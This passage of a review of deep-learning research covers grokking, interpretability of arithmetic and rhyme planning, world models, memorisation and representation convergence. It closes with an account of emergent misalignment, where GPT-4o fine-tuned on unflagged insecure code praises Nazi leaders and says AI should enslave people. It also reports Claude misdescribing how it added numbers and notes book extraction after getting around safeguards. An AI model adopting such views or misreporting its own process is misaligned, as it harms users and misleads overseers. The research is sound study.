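The delay depends on the amount of data. On a related task with 25–30% of the table used for training, removing one percentage point of the table from the training set raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose closer together in time. On some tables, the networks never generalised within the allowed number of steps. For x³ + xy² + y mod 97, they failed even when trained on 95% of the entries.

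Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, then worked out what one of these networks computes. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition mod 113, using 30% of the possible pairs of numbers, or about 3,830. It soon fitted these pairs perfectly, and after about 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

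### How the network adds

The network turns addition into rotation. It represents a number a as the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. Counting up by 113 makes exactly k full turns and returns to the same angle, so adding angles automatically takes the remainder. For the sum 100 + 50 with k = 14, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The embedding, which is the list of numbers that represents each symbol inside the network, supplies the cosine and sine of each angle. For 100, the angle is 140.2°, with cosine −0.768 and sine 0.640. For 50, it is 70.1°, with cosine 0.341 and sine 0.940.
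2. The attention and hidden layers combine these with the identities cos(x + y) = cos x·cos y − sin x·sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x·cos y + cos x·sin y. The results are −0.864 and −0.504, the cosine and sine of 210.3°, which is the angle for 37.
3. The output weights compare this angle with the angle of every possible answer c, which gives c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). The score is 1 for 37 and 0.71 for 38.
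4. The network does the same at several other frequencies and adds up the scores.

The last step is needed because a single frequency gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one. At k = 14, the answer 45 scores 0.998, since eight steps of 14 come to 112, almost a full turn. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies. The table shows the scores for four possible answers, with all five frequencies weighted equally.

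| Frequency k | 37 (correct) | 38 | 45 | 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5.0 | −2.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 53, so the correct one wins easily.

### Evidence that the network really works this way

A formula can match a network's outputs without describing how the network produces them, so Nanda and colleagues also checked the intermediate steps. The weights from the hidden units to the 113 output scores consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine at each of the five frequencies. The remainder has less than 0.55% of the total size. Along the ten matching directions, the cosines and sines of w(a + b) that step 2 requires accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in hidden activity.

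The best evidence comes from causal interventions. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. In another test, keeping only the part of the hidden activity that lies along the ten directions halved the loss. Keeping only the rest raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

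The loss was already tiny, about 0.00000024, and deleting parts of the network improved it because those parts were adding a little noise. These tests would have failed if the trigonometric description had only been a convenient summary of the outputs, so they are much stronger evidence than finding a circle in the embeddings.

### What happens during the delay

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the network's final method, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They calculated the training loss with the five frequencies removed from the outputs, and the loss with only those frequencies kept.

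For the first 1,400 passes, the training loss fell just as well with the five frequencies removed, so the network was memorising. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, its performance on the training pairs depended more and more on the five frequencies, although neither training loss nor test loss changed much. Test loss then dropped suddenly, while weight decay was removing the memorised answers. The network had therefore built the general method well before its test accuracy improved.

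*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a later explanation in which the two solutions compete. Memorising more pairs takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises, whereas the trigonometric method needs weights of about the same size for any number of pairs. Below some amount of data, memorising should therefore need smaller weights than the trigonometric method. This implies that a network that has already generalised should go back to memorising if its training continues on a small enough subset of the data, and that a training set near the threshold should lead to only partial generalisation. Experiments in 2023 confirmed both predictions, which is impressive because nobody had observed either effect before.

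Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, though. Nanda and colleagues' networks generalised only with weight decay or another regulariser, but the million-step run by Power and colleagues used no weight decay. Nanda and colleagues also admit they can't predict when the jump will occur. Their measures use the five frequencies, which they knew only from the finished network.

Grokking on its own is poor evidence that a network has found an algorithm. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, observed it in linear regression, which has no hidden layer to hold one. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it on images and text and eliminated it on arithmetic, partly by changing the size of the initial weights. The evidence for an algorithm in modular addition comes from the interventions, and would be just as good if the network had generalised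 immediately.

### A different method in a similar network

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on addition mod 59 and found that small changes to the architecture changed the method the networks learned. The method described above, which they call the Clock, has to multiply information about one number by information about the other, and attention makes this easy. When they fixed the attention so that it no longer depended on the input, the network still placed the numbers on a circle and reached 100% accuracy, but used a different method, which they call the Pizza.

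The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 10 + 6 all give 4. The midpoints of these pairs all lie on the line that joins 2 and 8, though not all at the same distance from the center. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units.

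The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 11 and 5 is the center of the clock face, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although the first sum is 4 and the second is 8. In symbols, the scores for an answer c are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)|·cos(w(a + b − c))

and the extra factor shrinks to zero for opposite numbers.

Zhong and colleagues tested this by restricting the network to one circle at a time. The Pizza formula then explained over 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. Accuracy fell to zero for pairs a particular distance apart, as the extra factor predicts. The network got 32.8% of sums right with its main circle alone and 91.4% with three circles, because pairs that are opposite on one circle aren't opposite on the others. The network with ordinary attention didn't have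 this weakness.

Both networks perform the same task with perfect accuracy, so neither the loss nor the test score can distinguish them. The architecture gives some indication of which algorithm a network uses. As Zhong and colleagues gradually increased attention, networks switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed more attention to switch.

The textbook example of a network learning an algorithm fits only a minority of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained on this task. Of the one-layer networks that reached 100% accuracy, 34% had embeddings that formed clean circles. With two to four layers, the figure was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those methods for later work. Their threshold for a clean circle was strict, so some of the remaining networks may have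 used a messier version of the Pizza algorithm.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) disputes how different the two methods are. It notes that units in both kinds of network respond to roughly evenly spaced numbers. One unit, for example, responds strongly to a number and to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. Several such units with different spacings can pick out a single answer, much as the Chinese Remainder Theorem identifies a number from its remainders under several divisors. Both networks run the same algorithm at that level of detail. This seems compatible with the results of Zhong and colleagues, because whether two networks count as using the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description is. Only the more detailed description predicts which sums will fail when one circle is left.

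### Deriving the circles from the training procedure

All of this work started from trained networks. A better test of a description of training is whether we can derive the circles from it without inspecting a trained network.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, do this for networks with one hidden layer. Their proofs assume small starting weights and an activation function that squares its input. The squaring explains most of the method. Suppose a hidden unit's weight for each number a is cos(w·a + φ), where φ is a fixed shift called the phase. Given a and b, the unit adds the two weights and squares the total:

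(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ))² = 2·cos²(w(a − b)/2)·(1 + cos(w(a + b) + 2φ))

The sum a + b now appears inside a cosine, although the network never multiplied a by b directly. This cosine has a phase of 2φ, so the unit's output weights need the same phase to line up with it. He and colleagues found this relation in trained networks, including some that used ReLU instead of squaring.

Each unit also produces unwanted terms that depend on its phase. If the phases of the units at one frequency are evenly spread, these terms cancel, and the score for c is proportional to cos²(w(a − b)/2)·cos(w(a + b − c)). Adding these scores over all frequencies gives a peak at the correct answer and two others, half as high, at 2a and 2b. The correct answer still scores highest, but He and colleagues call the network's output a "flawed indicator" of it because of the extra peaks.

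Their account of training explains why each unit ends up with only one frequency. A unit's initial random weights contain a little of every frequency. A frequency grows faster when it is already larger and when its input and output phases line up better, so a small early lead compounds until one frequency dominates. The two-layer network in the earlier proof picked out one entry from 1,000 through the same kind of compounding. Someone who knows the starting weights can therefore predict which frequency each unit will learn. However, most of the experiments train on the whole addition table, which leaves no sums for testing generalisation.

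*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) predicts the order of learning for a whole network that starts with very small weights. While a unit's weights are tiny, it has almost no effect on the output. Its growth depends on its utility, the average product of its output and the network's remaining error. The first unit to grow large reduces this error, and the loss drops. The process then repeats among the remaining units with the error that is left. For modular addition with squared activations, this implies that the network learns frequencies one at a time, from the largest Fourier coefficient to the smallest, as deep linear networks learn strong patterns before weak ones. Kunin and colleagues have proved that their procedure matches gradient descent in one simple kind of linear network, but there is no general proof yet.

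*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to networks trained with weight decay on part of the table, and finds that squared activations are enough for a network to generalise. Theorists can now derive much of what interpretability researchers found for this task, but they knew what they were trying to derive. Nobody predicted the trigonometric method from the training procedure before researchers found it in a network.

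### Board games, taxi routes and orbits

Unlike modular addition, some tasks require a network to keep track of something that is not stated in the input. Researchers say a network that does this has a world model.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, in which each move turns over some of the opponent's discs. The network was not given the board or the rules, and most of the games consisted of random legal moves. The next move it ranked highest was illegal only about once in 10,000 predictions. Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the network's hidden activity whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activity, was wrong for about a fifth of squares, while a probe with its own hidden layer was wrong for only 1.7%.

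A flexible probe might work out the board by itself, so Li and colleagues also changed the network's activity until the probe decoded a different board. The network's predictions then changed to moves that were legal on the new board. This worked even for positions that no legal game can reach, which the network can't have memorised.

The weak result for linear probes came from the choice of labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained probes to detect discs belonging to the player about to move, instead of black discs. The board could then be recovered almost perfectly with linear probes, and adding a single direction to the network's activity was enough to flip a disc in its representation of the board. The network plays both sides in turn, so this labelling suits its task better. A probe can therefore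 fail because researchers chose the wrong variable.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a less encouraging result for transformers trained on directions for New York taxi rides. The transformers almost always predicted a legal next turn. A network with a coherent map should also predict the same possible continuations for two routes that end at the same intersection, and different ones for routes that end at different intersections. The transformers did badly on tests of both. The street map that best fitted their predictions included streets that don't exist, some of which passed over other streets, and the transformers failed much more often when forced to take detours.

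The same tests gave a better result for an Othello network trained on random games, but not for one trained on championship games. Someone who knew only the loss and architecture would have missed this difference. Random games contain many more kinds of position, so the data may matter more than the task here.

A later experiment used planets instead of streets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict orbits in simulated solar systems, and its predictions were very accurate. When they fine-tuned it to predict the forces on the planets, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravitation. The formulas that best described those answers made no physical sense and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

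This is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't require the law that generated the data, but it doesn't show that the network merely memorised orbits. Astronomers before Newton could continue an ellipse from its shape and timing without knowing any forces. An Othello network that lost track of the discs would soon suggest illegal moves, but a network can predict orbits without representing forces, so the two results are compatible.

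### The same picture from different networks

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still be organized very differently inside. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, studied tiny networks that each draw one picture by taking a pixel's position as input and giving its color as output. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures over many generations by choosing which ones to breed from. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train networks with the same architecture to draw the same pictures.

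In the evolved network that draws a skull, changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye without affecting the rest of the face. In the network trained by gradient descent, similar changes distorted the picture in ways that made little sense. Kumar and colleagues call this second network's representation fractured, because it computes what should be one property, such as left-right symmetry, separately in several places. They also call it entangled, because changing one property affects others that should be independent.

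The researchers suspect that large models have the same problem, and that it limits how well those models learn new things. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because each trained network learned only one picture, and reusing parts gives no advantage in that task. The evolved networks had drawn a series of other pictures along the way, and the difference might come more from this history than from gradient descent. The comparison does show that perfect output doesn't guarantee good internal organisation.

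### Is deep learning a search for programs?

Some interpretability researchers and people at AI companies draw a broader conclusion from cases like modular addition. They think deep learning works because it is a practical form of program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs that fit given examples. Here, a program is a solution with reusable parts, made of simple steps that each use only a few inputs. They hypothesize that training tends to find simple programs of this kind.

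The idea comes from Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method from the 1960s. It assigns a weight to every program that could have produced the data, halving the weight for each additional bit of length. The method has strong guarantees, but no computer can carry it out, and even approximations take exponentially long. If training a network does something similar with a feasible amount of computation, that would explain why the same network generalises from true labels, which a short program can produce, but memorises random ones, which require a long list.

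Besides modular addition, supporters point to image classifiers in which a car detector gets its input from detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. They also cite proofs that deep networks can compute some step-by-step functions with far fewer units than shallow ones need.

A common objection is that calling a trained network a program adds nothing, because every program that turns inputs into outputs computes a function, and fitting functions to data is regression. People who evolve programs have long described their work as generalised curve fitting. Supporters of the term accept this, but they point out that someone who fits a polynomial has chosen a narrow family of functions in advance, while a large network can compute almost anything. They think we still need to explain why training produces solutions with reusable parts when the loss doesn't require them.

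The supporters seem right that the reply misses something. A network that had memorised all 12,769 sums would compute the same function as the trigonometric one, and the same curve would describe both. But removing a frequency from their outputs would affect the two networks differently. Predicting that difference requires a description of the steps each network uses, not just the function it computes.

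Another critic accepts the hypothesis but finds it unsurprising, because it is hard to imagine how else a network could solve complicated problems. This critic expects networks to be about as orderly as evolved organisms, with some reusable parts and many fragile connections between them, and expects training to find fairly simple programs but not the simplest ones. The evidence in this section fits this view better than the stronger version of the hypothesis.

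Supporters concede that the hypothesis is unproved and not yet precise. Programs are discrete but weights vary continuously, so if someone gradually changes the weights of a Clock network into those of a Pizza network, there is no obvious point at which one program becomes the other. Nobody has defined "program" in a way that solves this problem. Nobody knows, either, how gradient descent, which only follows the local slope, could find short programs when direct searches for them take so long.

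Training also sometimes fails to find a short program when one exists. Theodosis's example, the product of a hidden subset of 50 entries, can be written in a single line, but gradient descent can't feasibly learn it. Newton's law is also short, but the orbit network didn't use it. Training may well tend toward simple solutions, but what counts as simple must depend on the architecture and the update rule as well as the length of the program.

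Supporters of the hypothesis argue, reasonably, that most networks look messy because our tools are poor. Someone who measured individual transistors in a game console wouldn't find the game's program either, though it is there. But this explanation makes the hypothesis hard to test. If a tidy network confirms it and a messy one only means that our tools are poor, no result from interpretability could count against it.

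### How much toy tasks can show

Researchers chose modular addition because they could check the answer, but it also happens to suit this kind of analysis unusually well. The numbers form a cycle, so sines and cosines describe them naturally, and a Fourier transform of the weights gives a result that is easy to recognise. Strong weight decay also removes whatever the network's main method doesn't need. Nobody has a similar explanation of a network that failed to generalise on x³ + xy² + y, and a neat one may not exist.

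The example shows that gradient descent can produce an algorithm nobody specified, so training can do more than store examples. It doesn't show how often training produces such algorithms. To find out, researchers would need to take apart networks trained on a representative sample of tasks and report the failures along with the successes. The figures from Zhong and colleagues come closest, but they cover a single task. Nanda and colleagues warn that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures are specific to small networks on one problem.

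Simon and colleagues expect that a good theory of realistic deep learning will break down in many small, handcrafted cases, and they consider this acceptable. If they are right, a theory could be correct about language models even if it fails on modular addition, and one that explains modular addition perfectly might not extend to language models.

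## Evidence from large language models

Researchers therefore also have to test large language models directly. Unlike with modular addition, they can't check every possible input, but they can use what they know about a model's training to predict where it will make mistakes, and then see whether it does.

### Predicting errors from next-token training

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) derived predictions of this kind and tested them on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Because pretraining trains a model to predict the next token of Internet text, they expected its accuracy on any task to depend on how often the task appears in such text and how probable the correct answer is as a piece of text. They expected this even for tasks with only one right answer, where probability ought to be irrelevant.

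The argument about answers uses Bayes' rule. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to

P(input | output) · P(output)

The first factor measures how well the output accounts for the input, and the second is how probable the output is as text in general. Only one sentence accounts for a message in a simple cipher, so the first factor should be zero for every other sentence, and the second shouldn't matter. But a network's estimates are rarely exactly zero. Suppose a network's estimate of the first factor is 100 times higher for the correct sentence than for a similar wrong one, but the wrong one is 1,000 times more probable as ordinary text. The product of the two factors is then 10 times higher for the wrong sentence. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a network's answers should look as if it calculated these two factors, not that it actually does.

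They tested this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Internet forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers. The most probable answers were sentences from a news site. They made less probable answers by replacing some of the words with unlikely ones, and the least probable by also shuffling the word order. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was a shuffled one. In one message, it decoded the made-up name "Annathon" as "Annabeth".

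The frequency of the task mattered even more. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on common and rare versions of four tasks. The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit.

| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | Shift of 3 | 76% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Form an acronym | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Apply a formula | 9/5 · x + 32 | 33% | 7/5 · x + 31 | 0% |
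| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse order | 32% |

GPT-4 decoded messages whose letters had been shifted by 1, 3 or 13 places, the three most common shifts in web text, with at least 50% accuracy. Its accuracy was less than 3% on each of the other 22 shifts, although a person who can shift letters by 3 can also shift them by 2. Given a message with a shift of 12, it produced the fluent but unrelated sentence "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

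Sorting in reverse alphabetical order might simply be harder, so McCoy and colleagues also tested sorting numbers. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as its reverse, but it mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4's accuracy was 82% for ascending order and 80% for descending order. They also ruled out an inability to identify individual letters as the explanation, since both models spelled almost all of 1,000 test words correctly.

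One exception is that GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3 than on a shift of 13, even though 13 is by far the most common in the public collection of web text that McCoy and colleagues used for their counts. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may contain a different mix of documents. That is plausible, but if so, precise predictions require data that OpenAI hasn't released.

This is still an impressive success for a description of training. The prediction required knowing what the loss rewards and roughly what the data contain. Knowing only that the loss will fall would not have led anyone to compare a shift of 2 with a shift of 3. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) classifies the argument as computational-level analysis, which studies the problem a system has to solve rather than the steps it takes. The argument therefore gives the direction of an effect but not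 its size, which depends on how imprecise the network's estimates are. A precise enough network would show no effect.

### Retests on reasoning models

Reasoning models get further training with rewards and write out intermediate steps before they answer. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

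The difference between common and rare tasks had almost disappeared, perhaps because the tasks had become too easy. McCoy and colleagues therefore made sorting harder by using only words that start with the letter i. The model again did much better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. They also counted the tokens that the model generated before answering. It formed acronyms from first letters and from second letters with nearly equal accuracy (100% and 99.9%), but it used far more tokens for the second letters.

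McCoy and colleagues consider the results consistent with their approach, because o1 was trained in both reasoning and next-token prediction. This makes the approach harder to refute, because they can explain any improvement by the reasoning training and any remaining sensitivity to probability by pretraining. The token counts are better evidence, because they could easily have shown no difference.

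Later tests support the same conclusion. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) includes Atbash, a cipher that reverses the alphabet and is rarer in training text than shift ciphers. The reasoning model o4-mini did much better on it than the larger GPT-4o, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no comparable reasoning mode, did better than both. Reasoning training therefore isn't the only way to improve on unfamiliar tasks.

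*Strategy-Induct* (2026) tests a method for generating better task instructions. The method helped most with uncommon shifts, possibly because the instructions explained how to continue from Z back to A. Some weaker reasoning models improved too. If instructions alone can improve accuracy on rare shifts, the models could already carry out many of the necessary steps but often failed to apply them without help. All the models in these retests date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. Newer models may make too few mistakes on ciphers for their accuracy to show the effect.

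### How language models add

A model's patterns of errors and the information in its hidden layers are only indirect evidence of how it reaches its answers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares such information to the ripples from block letters thrown into a pond, which might reveal a word, though the pond doesn't use it for anything. Researchers therefore have to intervene on the model, as they did with the small networks.

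In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the components that matter when a language model answers prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They studied four models, mainly the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. They ran a model on one prompt while replacing a single component's activity with its activity on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". The component mattered if this made the answer to the second prompt more likely and the answer to the first less likely.

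Only a few attention heads mattered, and they copied the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the ordinary layers in the second half of the network produced the answer. Nikankin and colleagues then kept the important components and replaced the activity of all the others with its average over many prompts. The correct answer's score was 0.96, on a scale where 0 is the model with every component averaged and 1 is the intact model. In those later layers, about 200 units per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get the answers right.

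Most of these units followed simple rules. One responded to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when one of the inputs was even or fell within a certain range. No single rule gives the answer, but several together can. If one unit raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180 and another raises the scores of answers ending in 8, then 158, 168 and 178 get the largest boost, and a third rule can single out one of them. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and contrast it with both memorising every sum and following a general algorithm.

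An automatic test matched 91% of the important units to types of rule by checking whether each unit responds to the prompts its rule covers. Switching off all the units of one type lowered accuracy more on the prompts that the rule covers than on others. The average drop was only 29%, from a starting accuracy of 95%, because other rules still supported the right answer. In another model, Pythia, switching off the 25 most relevant units in each layer for a given prompt reduced accuracy almost to zero.

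Prompts that the model got wrong had slightly more relevant units on average, but these units gave the correct answer less support in total, so the errors didn't come from a shortage of rules. Nikankin and colleagues also examined released versions of Pythia from different points in training and found no earlier method that the rules had replaced. The rules built up gradually, without the late switch to a general method seen in small networks trained on modular addition.

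*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a more favorable account of similar parts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. It uses a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. Because single units in a language model usually respond to many unrelated things, the researchers trained a substitute for the model's ordinary layers with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. For a given prompt, they traced how the active features affect one another and the answer. This produces a hypothesis about the original model, which they tested by suppressing or adding features in that model and checking its output.

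For 36 + 59, they found two paths that work in parallel:

1. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
2. The other path works out the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

Whether this counts as an algorithm depends on how good the estimate is. If it is always less than 5 away from the true sum, only one possible answer has the right last digit, and the method is always correct. Here 95 is 3 away from the estimate and 85 is 7 away. If the estimate is sometimes less accurate than that, the method should produce some answers that are wrong by exactly 10. There is no particular reason to expect such errors from a set of unrelated rules, so counting them could help to distinguish the two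 accounts.

The feature for 6 and 9 was also more general than a rule for answering sums. It was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes, and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995. The year before the journal's first volume ends in 9, so adding 36 to it gives a year ending in 5. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The feature is closer to a subroutine than "heuristic" suggests, because the model reuses it in such different contexts.

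The two studies looked at different models and have different strengths. Nikankin and colleagues can account for almost all of the correct answer's score, but only on four-token prompts that the model answered correctly. They also had to define the types of rule themselves, and warn that models that split numbers into single digits might work differently. Lindsey and colleagues can follow longer chains of steps in a much wider range of tasks, but they say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captures a small fraction of what the model does. The method also doesn't explain why attention moves information where it does.

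Nobody predicted either account from the training procedure. The loss rewards correct digits after an equals sign, and many methods can produce them. Training does help to explain why Claude misdescribed its own method. When Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it had added 36 and 59, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. But when they traced the answer in this conversation, they found the same two parallel paths as before. Pretraining text contains many explanations of the school method, and next-token training rewards a model for reproducing them whether or not they match the activity that produced its answer. Someone who knew this could have predicted that the explanation would be unreliable, without knowing how the model adds.

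### Planning a rhyme

People sometimes infer from next-token training that a language model can't prepare for anything beyond the next token. When Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude writes rhymes, they similarly expected it to improvise the second line of a couplet and pick a rhyming word only when it got to the end. Their prompt asked for a couplet and gave the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude's second line ended with "rabbit".

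Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break before the second line. These features also affected the words leading up to the end of that line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that suited "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they added a feature for an unrelated word, "rabbit" or "green", at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan, or their method may miss some plans.

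The inference mistakenly treats the training target as a limit on what the network computes. Each prediction in a transformer can use activity from all the earlier positions, so the loss on the last word of a line has a gradient with respect to what the network computed at the line break. If preparing a rhyme there makes the last word more predictable, gradient descent can strengthen the weights that prepare it. A careful description of training would have shown that planning was possible, but not that it happens, or that it happens at the line break.

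The same holds for reasoning in several steps. Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas active between the question and the answer. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so it was using the state to find the capital rather than only recalling a memorised fact. They also found a shortcut from Dallas directly to Austin, so the model uses both methods at once. Next-token training rewards both because both raise the probability of the right word.

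### How much text a model stores

Language models memorise some of their training text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can memorise by training small transformers on random sequences, which, like random labels, can only be memorised. GPT-style models stored about 3.6 bits per weight.

If this figure applies to much larger models, the version of Olmo 3 with 32 billion weights could store about 115 billion bits. Its pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.02 bits per token. Storing a token takes 2 bits if the model would otherwise give it a probability of 0.25. At that rate, the model could memorise about 1% of its training text, even if it used its weights for nothing else. Most of its ability to predict text must come from patterns that many texts share.

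This limit still allows a model to memorise some books completely. A novel of 100,000 tokens needs about 200,000 bits at the same rate, less than two millionths of the total. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) looked for such books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. Because they had the models' weights, they could calculate the exact probability that a model would continue a passage word for word. They counted a passage of 50 tokens as memorised if this probability was at least one half, which requires an average probability of about 98.6% per token.

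By this measure, Llama 3.1, with 70 billion weights, had memorised 42% of the first *Harry Potter* book but 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel. Cooper and colleagues found that even the largest models they tested had not memorised most books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) also recovered long stretches of some books from commercial models, in some cases only after getting around their safeguards. Courts have since had to decide what such memorisation means for copyright.

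A description of training predicts the general pattern fairly well. Each extra copy of a passage in the data pushes gradient descent further toward making its exact wording more probable, while the memory the passage takes up stays the same. Famous books should therefore be easier to extract than obscure ones, because people quote and copy them more often. Predicting the percentage for a particular book would require knowing how often each part of it appears in the training data, information that isn't public for most commercial models.

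### Do different models form the same representations?

Simon and colleagues list shared representations among the regularities that a theory of training should explain. Lindsey and colleagues found representations shared across languages within a single model. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, many of the same features were active in all three. Replacing the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt produced a suitable synonym in each language. Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared more features across languages than a smaller model did.

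Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that models' representations converge as the models improve, even when one model learned from text and another from images. They reason that both kinds of data come from the same world, so models that predict either well should come to represent that world in similar ways.

Huh and colleagues used pictures with captions to compare image models with language models, whose units have nothing in common. For each picture, they measured how many of its nearest neighbours in an image model were also its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model. Better language models agreed more with the image models, but the highest score was only about 0.16, where 1 means that all the neighbours match. Chance would give about 0.01 with 1,000 pictures and ten neighbours each, so the agreement is real, but the representations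 are far from identical. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

The trend also depends on how similarity is measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that making networks wider or deeper can raise common similarity scores even when there is no real correspondence. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairs and measured the similarity that remained, which had to be accidental. After the correction, measures that compare the overall shape of two representations showed little convergence, but measures of which items are close neighbours still showed significant agreement.

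This weakens the hypothesis, but a useful part of it survives. Two models can agree that a picture of a dog is close to a picture of a wolf but disagree about how far both are from a picture of a car. We would expect next-token training to produce some agreement about which things are close together, because words for similar things appear in similar contexts. The training gives us much less reason to expect the whole arrangement to match, since even networks that compute the same function can differ internally.

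### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its answers to unrelated questions. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies it with a security flaw that it doesn't mention. They then asked the model ordinary questions, such as which historical figures it would invite to dinner or what it would do as ruler of the world.

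On eight questions the researchers had selected, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including praise for Nazi leaders, harmful advice and claims that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%, which is a better estimate of how it behaves in general. A later version of the paper, published in *Nature*, reports rates of up to 50% in a newer model.

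In the control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect, so learning to write code isn't the cause. In another control, the assistant gave the same insecure code, but users had asked for it for a computer security class. Misaligned answers almost disappeared, so the effect depends on the assistant giving flawed code to someone who hasn't asked for it. The model trained on insecure code also accepted harmful requests far less often than a model fine-tuned to remove its safeguards, so its training had done more than stop it from refusing.

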